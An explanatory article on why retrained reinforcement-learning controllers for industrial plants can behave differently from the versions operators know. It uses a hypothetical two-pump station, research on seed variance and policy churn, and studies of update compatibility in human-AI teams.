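# Keeping a learned plant controller's behaviour consistent when it is retrained

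## Learned plant controllers and what operators learn about them

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps industrial plants, such as refineries, waterworks and chemical reactors, at chosen temperatures, levels and flows. Most plant controllers follow rules that engineers wrote and tuned. A learned controller instead develops its rule through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulation of the plant, and comes to favour those that earn higher numerical scores. Plants change, so companies retrain these controllers from time to time. The new version can score as well as the old one, or better, and still respond differently to the same conditions. This is a problem for control-room operators, who rely largely on the controller's past behaviour to judge when to trust it and when to step in.

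### The layers of plant control

*Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) defines a controller as something that moves a plant's inputs, such as valves, to cancel out disturbances and hold the outputs near their setpoints. Disturbances are influences the controller cannot adjust, such as a cold night or a poor batch of raw material. A setpoint is the target value for a measurement.

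Large plants split control into layers. The bottom, regulatory layer consists mostly of proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers. Each compares one measurement with its setpoint and moves one valve or motor according to how big the error is, how much has built up and how fast it is changing. Above them, a supervisory layer adjusts their setpoints and keeps the plant inside its limits, often by model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the plant to work out the best moves some way ahead. A third layer may pick the most profitable operating point, though Skogestad notes that most plants do this by hand or inside the control layers instead. His rule of thumb is that each layer should run four to ten times slower than the one beneath, so that a loop has nearly reached its last setpoint before the next one arrives.

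Alarms and interlocks cover the cases that these layers fail to handle. An alarm alerts the operator to something that needs a response, while an interlock acts automatically, for instance by stopping a pump whose inlet has run dry. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an explainer from a maker of control equipment, describes a sequence in which the alarm comes first and a separate safety system takes over if the operator cannot correct the temperature or pressure. Some plants include the operator's response in their safety calculations. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British workplace-safety regulator, credits an alarm and the operator's response with cutting the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, or more than ten if the arrangement meets the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems.

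Learned controllers are used at more than one of these levels. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their employer, Liveline Technologies, has run in automotive plants since 2023. The learned controller chooses setpoints, and a PID controller running alongside it takes over when the learned one is unavailable, its setpoints fall out of range, or an operator overrides it. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several reinforcement-learning programs directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them one part of the unit at a time and left the plant's safety and interlock functions intact. Yokogawa's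 *"A world's first" is now routine* describes an earlier Yokogawa controller, which operates two valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant, as now routine equipment.

In *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, Badgwell and Bartusiak list "consistent" among five things that an industrial control technology must be. They thought reinforcement learning was more likely to tune controllers, advise operators during upsets and manage plant-wide disturbances than to replace PID or MPC. The AI models in Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, which are process models rather than reinforcement learning, also have an advisory role. They recommend operating conditions, and operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Operators can therefore see an odd choice before it affects the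 plant, whereas with a learned controller that acts directly, they may first notice one when a pump starts.

### States, actions, rewards and training runs

A small hypothetical pumping station has two identical pumps, A and B, which fill an elevated tank that supplies a town with water. Every 15 minutes, a learned controller chooses to run neither pump, A alone, B alone or both.

The *state* is the condition of the station at one of these moments: the tank level, the demand, the hour, which pumps are running. (A controller often receives only part of this, in the form of measurements, and the literature tends to call the measurements the state as well.) The *action* is the choice among the four settings. After each action the training program computes a *reward*, a number that expresses what the owners want. Here it might be a point for a tank level inside its limits, less a charge for electricity.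 The *return* is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps the state to the action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and that expected return is the score by which engineers usually compare policies. Process engineers often flip the sign and minimize a cost instead, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) do in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*; nothing of substance changes.

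Real pumping problems have the same structure but more variables. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a utility's records from 2019 to 2023 to simulate a network with six tanks and six pump or valve stations. Its controller also acts every 15 minutes. In the controller's fuller version, the state has 103 numbers (six tank levels, the time and 96 electricity tariffs), the action has six settings, and the reward weights keeping the tanks within limits at 0.7 and energy cost at 0.3.

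A *training run* is one complete execution of the training procedure, and it yields one policy. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, spell out the steps for a controller that switches heaters in a simulated submarine cooling loop:

1. The program fills two neural networks with random numbers. The "actor" will choose the actions, and the "critic" will estimate the return to expect from each state.
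2. The actor runs the simulated plant for one episode, a fixed number of time steps.
3. The program records the states, actions and rewards.
4. It adjusts the critic to predict the return better, and the actor towards the actions that turned out better than the critic had predicted.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the return levels off or a preset number of episodes has passed.

Chance affects the initial networks, the actions that the actor tries, and the loop's starting temperature and tilt, which Montana and colleagues drew at random for each episode. The *random seed* is the number that fixes all these draws. A run with a different seed takes a different course and quite often leads to a different policy.

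A trained controller can still act partly at random in operation. Its actor assigns a probability to each action, and engineers can set the controller either to sample from those probabilities or to always take the most likely action. When Montana and colleagues switched from sampling to the most likely action, the number of heaters in use varied less. Operators are more likely to learn how a controller behaves if it responds the same way each time to the same conditions.

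### Why companies retrain

The *deployed controller* is the version now running the plant, the one operators know. A *candidate controller* is a retrained version that might replace it. Engineers retrain controllers for several reasons, the most common being that the plant has changed since the deployed controller was trained. Deposits build up in pipes and heat exchangers (fouling), catalysts lose activity and tools wear. Maintenance crews also fit new parts, which changes the plant's response abruptly. The feed changes too. For example, the polymers in Liveline's plants differ in viscosity, filler and moisture from one supplier to the next. Similarly, a new housing estate shifts the pattern of demand on a waterworks.

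Liveline's scheduling software checks each plant weekly and starts a retraining cycle when performance drops, equipment changes or enough new data has accumulated. Gu and colleagues report an average of 3.2 cycles per product per quarter, 32% triggered by falling performance and 68% by equipment or process changes. Of the retrained models, 78% passed their tests. If every model that passed were released, operators would get a new controller for a given product about every five weeks. These figures are Liveline's own and cover only polymer lines. A plant with steadier raw materials may go far longer between updates.

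Owners also change their minds about what they want, and a revised reward produces a different controller even if the plant hasn't changed. Patel and colleagues trained one controller to keep the tanks within limits and another to hold down energy cost as well. On 330 simulated cases, the first cut limit violations by 93% compared with the utility's historical operation but raised cost by 1.1%, while the second cut violations by 87% and lowered cost by 0.2%. They then restricted a third controller to 12 changes of setting a day instead of 96, because constant switching could cause trouble with the equipment. It ran the pumps more smoothly but kept the tanks within limits less well. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller with an internal model of the plant that engineers update at regular intervals. Operators can also change this controller's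 reward themselves after training.

A better learning algorithm is also a reason. In every cycle, Liveline trains candidates with several algorithms and keeps the highest-scoring candidate, so a routine refresh may install a controller trained with a different algorithm than its predecessor.

### What an operator's experience consists of

Researchers studied what operators know about a process well before learned controllers were in use. *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task* (Bainbridge, 1974) describes experienced operators and university students thinking aloud as they ran a simulated steelworks. They had to share electricity among five furnaces without exceeding a cap in any half-hour. The two groups hardly differed on measures of control behaviour, but their commentary differed. The students reacted to errors in power use after they appeared, while the experienced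 operators kept track of which furnace would change stage next, worked out how that would affect the total, and often had an action ready. If a coming change would cancel a present excess, the experienced operators left the controls alone.

Bainbridge's subjects worked the controls themselves. When a learned controller is in charge, the operator has to predict the plant and the controller together. The operator's *mental model* is their expectation of what the controller will do in a given situation and where it will fail. Much of it is about how the controller ordinarily responds, including which way it moves things, how far and how soon. At the invented station, operators have learned that pump A starts first as the level falls and that B joins only under heavy demand. They also know what tends to come before trouble and when to take over. For example, if both pumps have run for an hour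 and the level is still dropping, they suspect a burst main and switch to manual.

Such expectations save effort, but they go out of date. Bainbridge noticed that an operator who had planned an action for a coming event might still carry it out after another event had made it unnecessary, because he had not repeated the prediction. Operators build their expectations on training simulators and on the job, according to the conference abstract *How Does a Control Room Operator Identify the Process?* When the controller is updated, the simulator and the operators' experience both lag behind. Trainees on a simulator that still contains the old controller practise with behaviour the plant no longer shows.

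Plants have some experience of this from MPC, whose moves can puzzle operators used to single loops. The review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) notes that operators may switch MPC off when they do not fully understand or trust what it does. Liveline saw something similar when, for six months at one plant, it stopped penalising setpoints far from established practice in its scoring. Operators then overrode 23% of the controllers it deployed, although all of them had met the thresholds for accuracy and process stability. That figure is rough, since no whole number out of the trial's 15 controllers equals 23%. Gu and colleagues give no comparable override rate with the penalty in place.

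Operators also lose their skill at taking over from the controller when they don't practise. An engineer quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* observes that operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move things once MPC is out of service. Engineer Live reports far fewer manual interventions at Aramco's Fadhili plant since the learned controllers were introduced, so operators there get less practice.

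### Score, actions and path

Whether a retrained controller "behaves the same" depends on what one compares. It could be the score, or the actions the controller takes in given states, or the path that the plant follows as a result (how the tank level rises and falls over a day). Bloor and colleagues give the formula that connects them. The probability of a path $\tau$, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions, is

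$$p_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ describes where the plant starts, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the controller takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the last factor is the probability that the plant then moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The score is the average return over all paths, weighted by each path's probability.

The score can change even when the controller does not. If the station's pipes foul, the policy still picks the same action in the same state, but the tank fills more slowly, so the path changes and the score falls. If the price of electricity rises and is not part of the state, the path stays the same and only the score falls.

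Retraining changes $\pi$, and very different policies can have the same score because it is an average. One candidate might fill the tank in a single long run at night, where the deployed controller topped it up through the day, and earn the same return. In a more awkward case at the invented station, the retrained controller starts B first as the level falls and adds A only under heavy demand. The pumps are identical, so the tank level, electricity bill and return are exactly the same as before. But the action differs in every state where the old controller would have run just one pump.

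An engineer who checks the return or the chart of tank levels will find no difference, but the operators will notice one. They have always taken the sound of B starting to mean heavy demand, and B now starts on ordinary days. Some will look for a surge that isn't there or conclude that A has failed. When demand really is heavy, the second pump to start will be A, whose start they have learned to ignore.

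## Why two training runs produce different controllers

Training depends on chance at several points, so running the same program twice can produce different controllers. At the invented pumping station, the engineers updated the simulator, ran the same training program again and got a controller that starts pump B first, which nobody had asked for. This might have happened even if they hadn't changed the simulator.

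### Where chance enters a run

The networks start with random numbers, called weights, so even an untrained actor is more likely to choose some actions than others. In a typical state, one set of initial weights might give a 27% chance of starting only pump A and a 23% chance of starting only pump B, while another set might reverse the figures. Training adjusts the weights from these starting values.

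The actor's actions then determine what data the program can learn from. Suppose the actor happens to start A on several quiet nights and B on several busy mornings. The tank fills well after A starts and poorly after B does. With enough records, the critic would learn that demand explains the difference, but early in training it has few, so its estimate of the return from starting A rises. The actor then chooses A more often, which leaves the program with fewer new records of B to correct its low estimate for B. Programs that learn from a fixed set of examples avoid this loop because an early error doesn't affect which examples come later.

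*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem to isolate the effect of the data. The problem has one state, the action is any number between −5 and 5, and the reward has two equally high peaks, at −2 and 2. The researchers trained a policy on a fixed set of records, all of actions between −3 and 0. The policy learned the peak at −2, which the records covered. When the researchers increased the bonus for acting randomly, the policy drifted towards actions for which it had no data and ended on neither peak.

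Many algorithms store their records and update the networks from small random batches of them. Each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so using the same records in a different order gives different final weights.

Two runs with the same seed can also diverge, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the sum. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and in some operations the order of addition varies from run to run. A difference this small has no practical effect until it changes the choice between two almost equal actions, after which the simulated plant follows a different course. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance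 Unavoidable in RL?*, list hardware scheduling among the details that often have an outsized effect on performance, though they did not measure its effect themselves. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

Changing the software can have a far larger effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three published implementations of one algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The networks were all the same size. Over five runs each, the average return was 1,939 with one implementation, 834 with another and 205 with the third. A company that upgrades its software library between trainings may therefore change the algorithm unintentionally.

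Finally, the controller can depend on when training stops. People often stop once the return levels off, but the policy can keep changing after that, even if the return barely changes.

### Policy churn

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a policy changes from one update to the next in two programs that play Atari video games, DoubleDQN and R2D2. In both, a network estimates the expected return from each action, and the *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimate. After each update, the researchers counted the states in which the top action had changed.

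Across 15 games with three seeds each, a single update changed the greedy action, the one the program rates highest, in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Schaul and colleagues had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At 10% per update, a program that makes ten million updates would change its action an average of a million times in each state. Much of this change cannot be improvement, because the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when scores had stopped changing.

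This happens because one network serves every state. An update uses a small batch, 32 recorded steps in DoubleDQN's case, but the weights it changes also affect the network's estimates for all other states. Suppose that at 3 a.m. the station's network rates starting A at 8.41 and starting B at 8.40. An update using records only from busy mornings might change those ratings to 8.39 and 8.40, so the controller would start B instead. Tang and Berseth, in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), define churn as such changes in states outside the batch. They add that churn in the estimates and churn in the policy reinforce each other, because new estimates alter the policy, and the altered policy has different returns, which the network must then estimate.

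Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn. It stayed high when they froze the data partway through training and when they replaced the network's moving targets with the returns actually obtained. It fell sharply only when they reduced the learning to a linear function, which points to deep networks as the main cause. Near-equal estimates also contribute, since an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the rest cut churn substantially. However, most switches were between actions with different effects, and giving the programs redundant buttons hardly changed the rate.

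Because of churn, the policy you get depends on exactly when training stops. If the station's controller churned at 5%, saving the policy one update later would change about five of its 96 decisions a day. The 5% is only illustrative, since these experiments did not measure a pump controller. R2D2's churn dropped late in training, while DoubleDQN's did not. The same average churn could also come from actions changing occasionally in many states or constantly in a few.

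Suppressing churn during training can backfire, because churn is one way these programs try new actions. DoubleDQN learned well in many games without any deliberately random actions. When Schaul and colleagues made it act on an older copy of its network, still without random actions, most of the churn disappeared from its behaviour and performance collapsed in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit of churn, so the programs churn far more than necessary.

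### Reusing the seed

Engineers can usually repeat a training run by reusing its seed with the same code, data and hardware. This stops working once the plant model or the data changes, because a seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but the effect of each number depends on everything else in the run.

Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and starts pump A if the number is below A's current probability. In the original run the draw is 0.505, A's probability is 0.51, and A starts. In the retraining run the simulated pipes are fouled, so earlier updates came out slightly differently and A's probability is 0.50. The draw is again 0.505, but now B starts, and every later state and record can differ. New data changes the batches in a similar way. After the engineers add a month of data and drop the oldest, a draw that once picked a record from a dry night in March picks a different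 one.

A training run's starting point may determine little of its outcome. Bjorck and colleagues trained controllers for simulated bodies from camera images. For each of five tasks, they drew ten combinations of initial weights and first random experience, and from each combination they started two runs that shared nothing else. The scores of the paired runs barely correlated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists sensitivity to initialization among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning, but the scores on these tasks do not support that. However, ten pairs per task could miss a moderate correlation, and two runs with different scores might still share some behaviours.

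*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) comes closer to testing the reuse of a seed on new data. Cowling trained a robot arm to put a green ball in a basket, using 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 recorded demonstrations and the same numbered seeds at each size. This was imitation learning, in which the program copies demonstrations and receives no reward. With the Diffusion Policy method and 100 demonstrations, seed 1 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and seed 3 in none of 20. With 200 demonstrations, seed 1 succeeded in 3 of 10, while seed 3 succeeded in 7 of 10 and then, in a repeat test six days later, in 2 of 10. Any advantage seed 1 had at 100 demonstrations did not clearly carry over to 200.

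Results from a method called ACT weakly suggested the opposite. In ACT the seed also sets the initial weights, and seed 0 had the fewest successes, or tied for the fewest, at four of the five sizes. It succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts, compared with 27 or 28 for each of the other seeds. Cowling picked out seed 0 only after seeing the results and does not claim an effect.

### Ties and near-ties at the pumping station

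Chance can decide how a controller behaves only where the reward leaves the matter open. At the invented station, "A first" and "B first" tie because the pumps are identical. Let $\sigma$ stand for swapping the labels A and B wherever they appear in a state or an action. The swap changes neither the reward nor the plant's response:

$$r(\sigma s, \sigma a) = r(s, a), \qquad p(\sigma s' \mid \sigma s, \sigma a) = p(s' \mid s, a)$$

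Every policy $\pi$ therefore has a mirror image, $\pi^{\sigma}(a \mid s) = \pi(\sigma a \mid \sigma s)$, which earns the same expected return as long as swapping the pumps leaves the distribution of starting conditions unchanged. "A first" and its mirror image, "B first", are then equally good, so a longer run or a better algorithm can't determine which one to prefer.

Many other policies tie with these two. The reward has no penalty for switching pumps, so whenever one pump is enough, either will do. If that happens ten times in a day, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally good sequences of pump choices. Some use A in the morning and B in the afternoon. Others swap pumps every 15 minutes, which operators would find very odd, but they earn the same maximum reward.

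Chance settles the tie, for example when the actor happens to try A on quiet nights. If the actor comes to choose A 60% of the time, nothing in the reward pushes that share back to 50%, and further errors in the estimates can move it to 100% or zero.

Exact ties occur only with identical equipment. Near-ties, such as those between similar start thresholds, are probably more common. Suppose the tank is 5 metres deep, the pumps lift water about 50 metres and electricity costs the same all day. The deployed controller starts the first pump when the tank falls to 40% full, and a candidate starts it at 44%. Both keep the tank within its limits. The candidate holds the water at most 20 centimetres higher, so it uses at most about 0.4% more electricity. But if the level falls by four percentage points an hour, the pump starts an hour earlier than operators expect.

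Training could in principle detect a 0.4% difference in returns, but the error in its estimates would have to be smaller than that, despite the noise from varying demand. For comparison, the two controllers that Patel and colleagues trained with different rewards for a real water network differed by only 1.3 percentage points in energy cost.

Some simulated tasks allow even more variation in a controller's actions. Bjorck and colleagues took policies that had learned to make a simulated body walk and replaced a growing share of their actions with random ones. The return fell gradually, so a policy could get many actions wrong and still make the body walk fairly well.

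Chemical plants can have near-ties without any duplicate equipment. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, simulate a polymerisation reactor. Every half-hour, the controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. Away from the setpoints, the reward is the drop in total error since the previous step:

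$$r_t = \left(|e_C| + |e_T|\right)_{t-1} - \left(|e_C| + |e_T|\right)_{t}$$

Here $e_C$ is the error in polymer concentration, in kilograms per cubic metre, and $e_T$ is the error in temperature, in kelvins. Removing 2 kg/m³ of concentration error raises the reward by the same amount as removing 2 K of temperature error, so one controller might correct the temperature first and another the concentration, for nearly the same return. The reaction runs away at around 365 K, and the large penalty for this rules out some routes. Among the safe routes, the formula weights the two errors equally and includes no penalty for moving the feed or the coolant.

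### What the studies of scores found

Most experiments on run-to-run variation compare returns or game scores. They show how unreliable a single run is as a measure of an algorithm, but they cannot distinguish controllers that act differently and score the same.

In the best-known demonstration that the seed alone can change the result, Henderson and colleagues trained HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016), as if they came from two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two fives in 126 ways, so this comparison shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it does. Their confidence intervals give a better idea of the usual spread. For another algorithm, proximal policy optimization, the average return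 on HalfCheetah was 3,043, with a 95% interval from 1,920 to 4,165.

Scores can also vary widely when the same trained policy plays again. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each and had every trained policy play 100 games. In some cases all ten seeds had a similar spread of scores, so any apparent difference between them would have come from which games someone happened to look at. But in Space Invaders, the pooled scores formed two clusters, which reflected differences between seeds. In Q\*bert, individual policies trained with the A2C algorithm had two clusters of their own. Their average score of 2,425 fell between the clusters and was among the scores they got least often.

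This matters for companies that train several candidates and keep the best, as Liveline does. Clary and colleagues point out that the top-scoring candidate tends to owe part of its score to luck. The more the scores vary, the more luck contributes, and the more likely the company is to choose an erratic policy over a steady one that is slightly better.

Bjorck and colleagues asked whether the variation is inevitable. They trained a leading algorithm of the time on the five tasks where earlier results had varied most, using 40 seeds for each. In the walking task, a few runs learned nothing in the first 500 episodes, and most of these never recovered. The other runs were fairly alike.

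The researchers traced the failures to the actor's last step, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The function is almost flat for very large inputs, so small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the action and learning stalls. All the runs seemed to start in this condition, though most got out of it. Rescaling the values in the network's second-to-last layer prevented much of the problem and, together with other changes, cut the average standard deviation of the scores across 21 tasks by more than a factor of three. Engineers can therefore remove some of the variation between runs, but bringing the scores closer together does not make the successful runs learn the same gait.

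In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.520 with a reward for correct decisions alone and 0.549 with a reward that also encouraged it to rely on its own written reasoning. When the researchers repeated the training with other seeds, scores under a single reward varied by at least the difference between these scores, so they treated the two results as equal. If the owner of a plant controller revises its reward and trains it once, a change in the score may likewise have nothing to do with the revision.

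### What the studies of behaviour found

Fewer of these experiments measure the actions themselves. Schaul and colleagues compared actions within a single run. Hussing and colleagues compared them between finished runs, with ten seeds on each of 18 simulated control tasks. They collected the states that the trained policies visited and compared the probabilities that each pair of policies gave to the possible actions in those states. Both standard algorithms they tested achieved high returns, but the differences between runs were very large. They also developed a method, described in a later section, that reduced those differences about a hundredfold without lowering returns.

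Their measure magnifies small differences when policies act with little randomness, so its value alone is hard to interpret. The filmed runs are easier to judge. The researchers started three policies for a running task from the same position and watched 25 steps. One policy began with a small hop, another with a walk, and the third with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump. The same program produced all three, and the researchers deliberately changed only the seed.

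Cowling did the equivalent on a physical arm in September and October 2026. He recorded whether the arm started moving, reached the ball, carried it and delivered it, which makes it possible to see where the seeds differ. In the case of SmolVLA, a small pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction, they differed at the very first stage. These are the results for four seeds trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with ten attempts each:

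| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm never started | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Arm started | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Ball delivered | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Once the arm was moving, the four runs did about equally well, as far as such small numbers can show. The demonstrations typically began with almost three seconds before the operator moved, and Cowling suggests that chance in training determined how strongly each model learned that pause. SmolVLA starts from pretrained weights, so the seeds changed only the order of the data and the noise in training. Those changes were apparently enough to make the arm always start in one run and usually stand still in another.

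Diffusion Policy's two seeds recovered differently from missed grasps. Trained on 100 demonstrations, both nearly always missed the ball at the first grasp. Seed 1 tried again and reached it in 7 of 10 attempts, while seed 3 reached it in 2 of 20. An operator who had learned from seed 1 to wait after a miss would usually find that seed 3 did not recover.

For the other two methods, ACT and a larger pretrained model called π0.5, success counts varied between seeds little more than they would by chance. Cowling warns that this does not prove the seeds behave alike. When he tested the same trained model twice on the same ten ball positions, the number of successes differed by two on average. With ten attempts per seed, only differences as large as SmolVLA's would stand out.

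These experiments used video games, simulated bodies, a conversation and a robot arm, not plants, so their percentages may not carry over to pumps and reactors. A supervisory controller that moves setpoints within narrow limits has less room to vary than a simulated runner. But plants have many duplicate pumps, heaters and furnaces, which create exact ties.

The training method also matters. Durkin and colleagues train their reactor controller entirely on stored records, so exploration cannot change the data. Initial weights and batch order still vary between runs. The records also contain many responses to similar conditions, because they come from 100 conventional controllers with different tunings, some cautious and some aggressive.

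An engineer can measure how much the controllers for a particular plant differ by training several with different seeds and comparing their actions. The computing time need not be prohibitive. Hussing and colleagues trained all ten seeds of a task at once on one graphics processor, typically in 8 to 48 hours, although a detailed plant simulator may run much more slowly than their simulated bodies.

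## How an update that improves a system can make its users perform worse

Swapping the two pumps at the invented station doesn't change the tank level, the bill or the return, so any harm must come through the operators, who expect the old order. Most research on this kind of harm studies a simpler arrangement, where a program recommends an answer and a person either accepts it or works out the answer another way. People do this well once they know which cases the program tends to get wrong. An update can move the errors to cases where people have learned to trust the program, so they accept wrong answers even if the program makes fewer errors in total.

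### The box-sorting experiment

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with an online game, described in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and the shorter *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Players recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, sorted box-like objects into "defective" and "not defective". An AI called Marvin suggested a label for each object. A player could accept the label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

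The researchers set the true labels at random, so players could not get better at judging the boxes themselves and could only learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong. Marvin's mistakes followed a rule about visible features (for example, it might mislabel every box that was both blue and square). Players had to work out this rule, called the *error boundary*, from the pay they got after each decision.

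Each game had 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and at the 75th object the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group of players, the new Marvin made mistakes on the same kind of object as before, but less often. A second group got a *compatible* update, which narrowed the kind of object Marvin got wrong, for example to small blue squares only, and still labelled correctly everything the old version had. The third group got an *incompatible* update, which made mistakes on objects that the old version had labelled correctly.

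Players did better after the compatible update. After the incompatible one, they did worse than the researchers projected they would have done with the old, less accurate Marvin. They had to learn the new boundary by losing money, and their results levelled off again once they had adjusted.

The projection is a weak point because it is extrapolated, and no group played all 150 rounds with the old Marvin. If the projected line is too high, for instance because players tire towards the end, the comparison overstates the harm. The new boundary also involved three features where the old one had two, and Bansal and colleagues found that people learn boundaries with fewer features more easily. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the harder boundary rather than from the change itself. The gap between the compatible and incompatible groups doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and both groups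 had a three-feature boundary at 85% accuracy. However, players with the compatible update could ignore the third feature and lose very little.

### What an outdated expectation costs

The payoffs show how five points of accuracy can leave a player poorer. If Marvin's accuracy is $q$, a player who accepts every label earns on average

$$4q - 16(1-q) = 20q - 16 \text{ cents per object}$$

which is exactly zero at 80%. Pressing "compute" every time also earns zero, so with the old Marvin, players could only make money by learning its error boundary. Suppose Marvin is always wrong inside the boundary and always right outside it. A player who knows the boundary accepts the right labels, computes the rest and earns $4q$, or 3.2 cents per object.

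Now let $n$ be the share of all objects that the old Marvin labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A player who sticks to the old rule still accepts 80% of the labels, but some of those are now wrong:

$$4(0.80 - n) - 16n = 3.2 - 20n$$

Each percentage point of new errors costs this player 0.2 cents per object. A player who fully masters the new Marvin earns 3.4 cents per object, 0.2 cents more than with the old Marvin. So one percentage point of unnoticed new errors cancels the most a player could gain from the update.

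In the worst case the old and new errors do not overlap at all, and $n$ is 15%. These are the average earnings in cents per object:

| What the player does | Old Marvin | Compatible update | Incompatible update, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follows the old rule | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Knows the current rule | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After the incompatible update in the last column, a newcomer who accepts everything earns five times as much as an experienced player who follows the old rule. The experienced player's earnings would also drop under a lighter penalty, though less steeply. If a wrong label cost only 4 cents, they would fall from 3.2 cents to 2.0, while the newcomer would earn 2.8.

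### Compatibility and new errors

A *new error*, also called a negative flip, is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility score* as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))\, A(x, h_2(x))}{\sum_x A(x, h_1(x))}$$

Here $h_1$ is the old version, $h_2$ is the new one, and $A$ is 1 if the recommended action suits case $x$ and 0 otherwise. The score is 1 if there are no new errors and 0 if the new version fails every case the old one got right. The lowest score in the table is 65/80, or 0.81.

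An update with a score of 1 is *globally compatible*, meaning it is safe for any user of the old version, whatever that user trusted it to do. Bansal and colleagues also define a weaker condition, under which an update is *locally compatible* with one person's mental model if it adds no errors in the cases where that person trusted the old version. New errors in other cases do not harm that person, who was already checking those cases.

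A high compatibility score does not rule out a serious problem. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), the researchers' account of the work for general readers, gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a 95%-accurate diagnosis model with her older patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but adds errors among those patients. In every 100 cases, the old model got 95 right and the new one gets only 2 wrong, so at least 93 of those 95 are still right and the compatibility score cannot be below 0.979. But if older patients are a tenth of all patients and all the new model's errors fall on them, it is wrong about one older patient in five. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, likewise point out that an update can improve a system overall and still hurt individual users.

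The compatibility score also depends on which actions count as correct. At the pumping station, either pump is suitable when one is enough, so the controller that starts B first makes no new errors and has a perfect score of 1, but it still confuses its operators. The score therefore covers only part of what matters when a company replaces a controller.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how compatible ordinary retraining is. They used records from three fields where people consult predictions of whether a convict will reoffend, a borrower will fail to repay or a hospital patient will die. For each field they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. They did this with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, and with a small neural network. They measured performance by the area under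 the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random case with the outcome (such as a patient who died) above a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Prediction | ROC area, old | ROC area, new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
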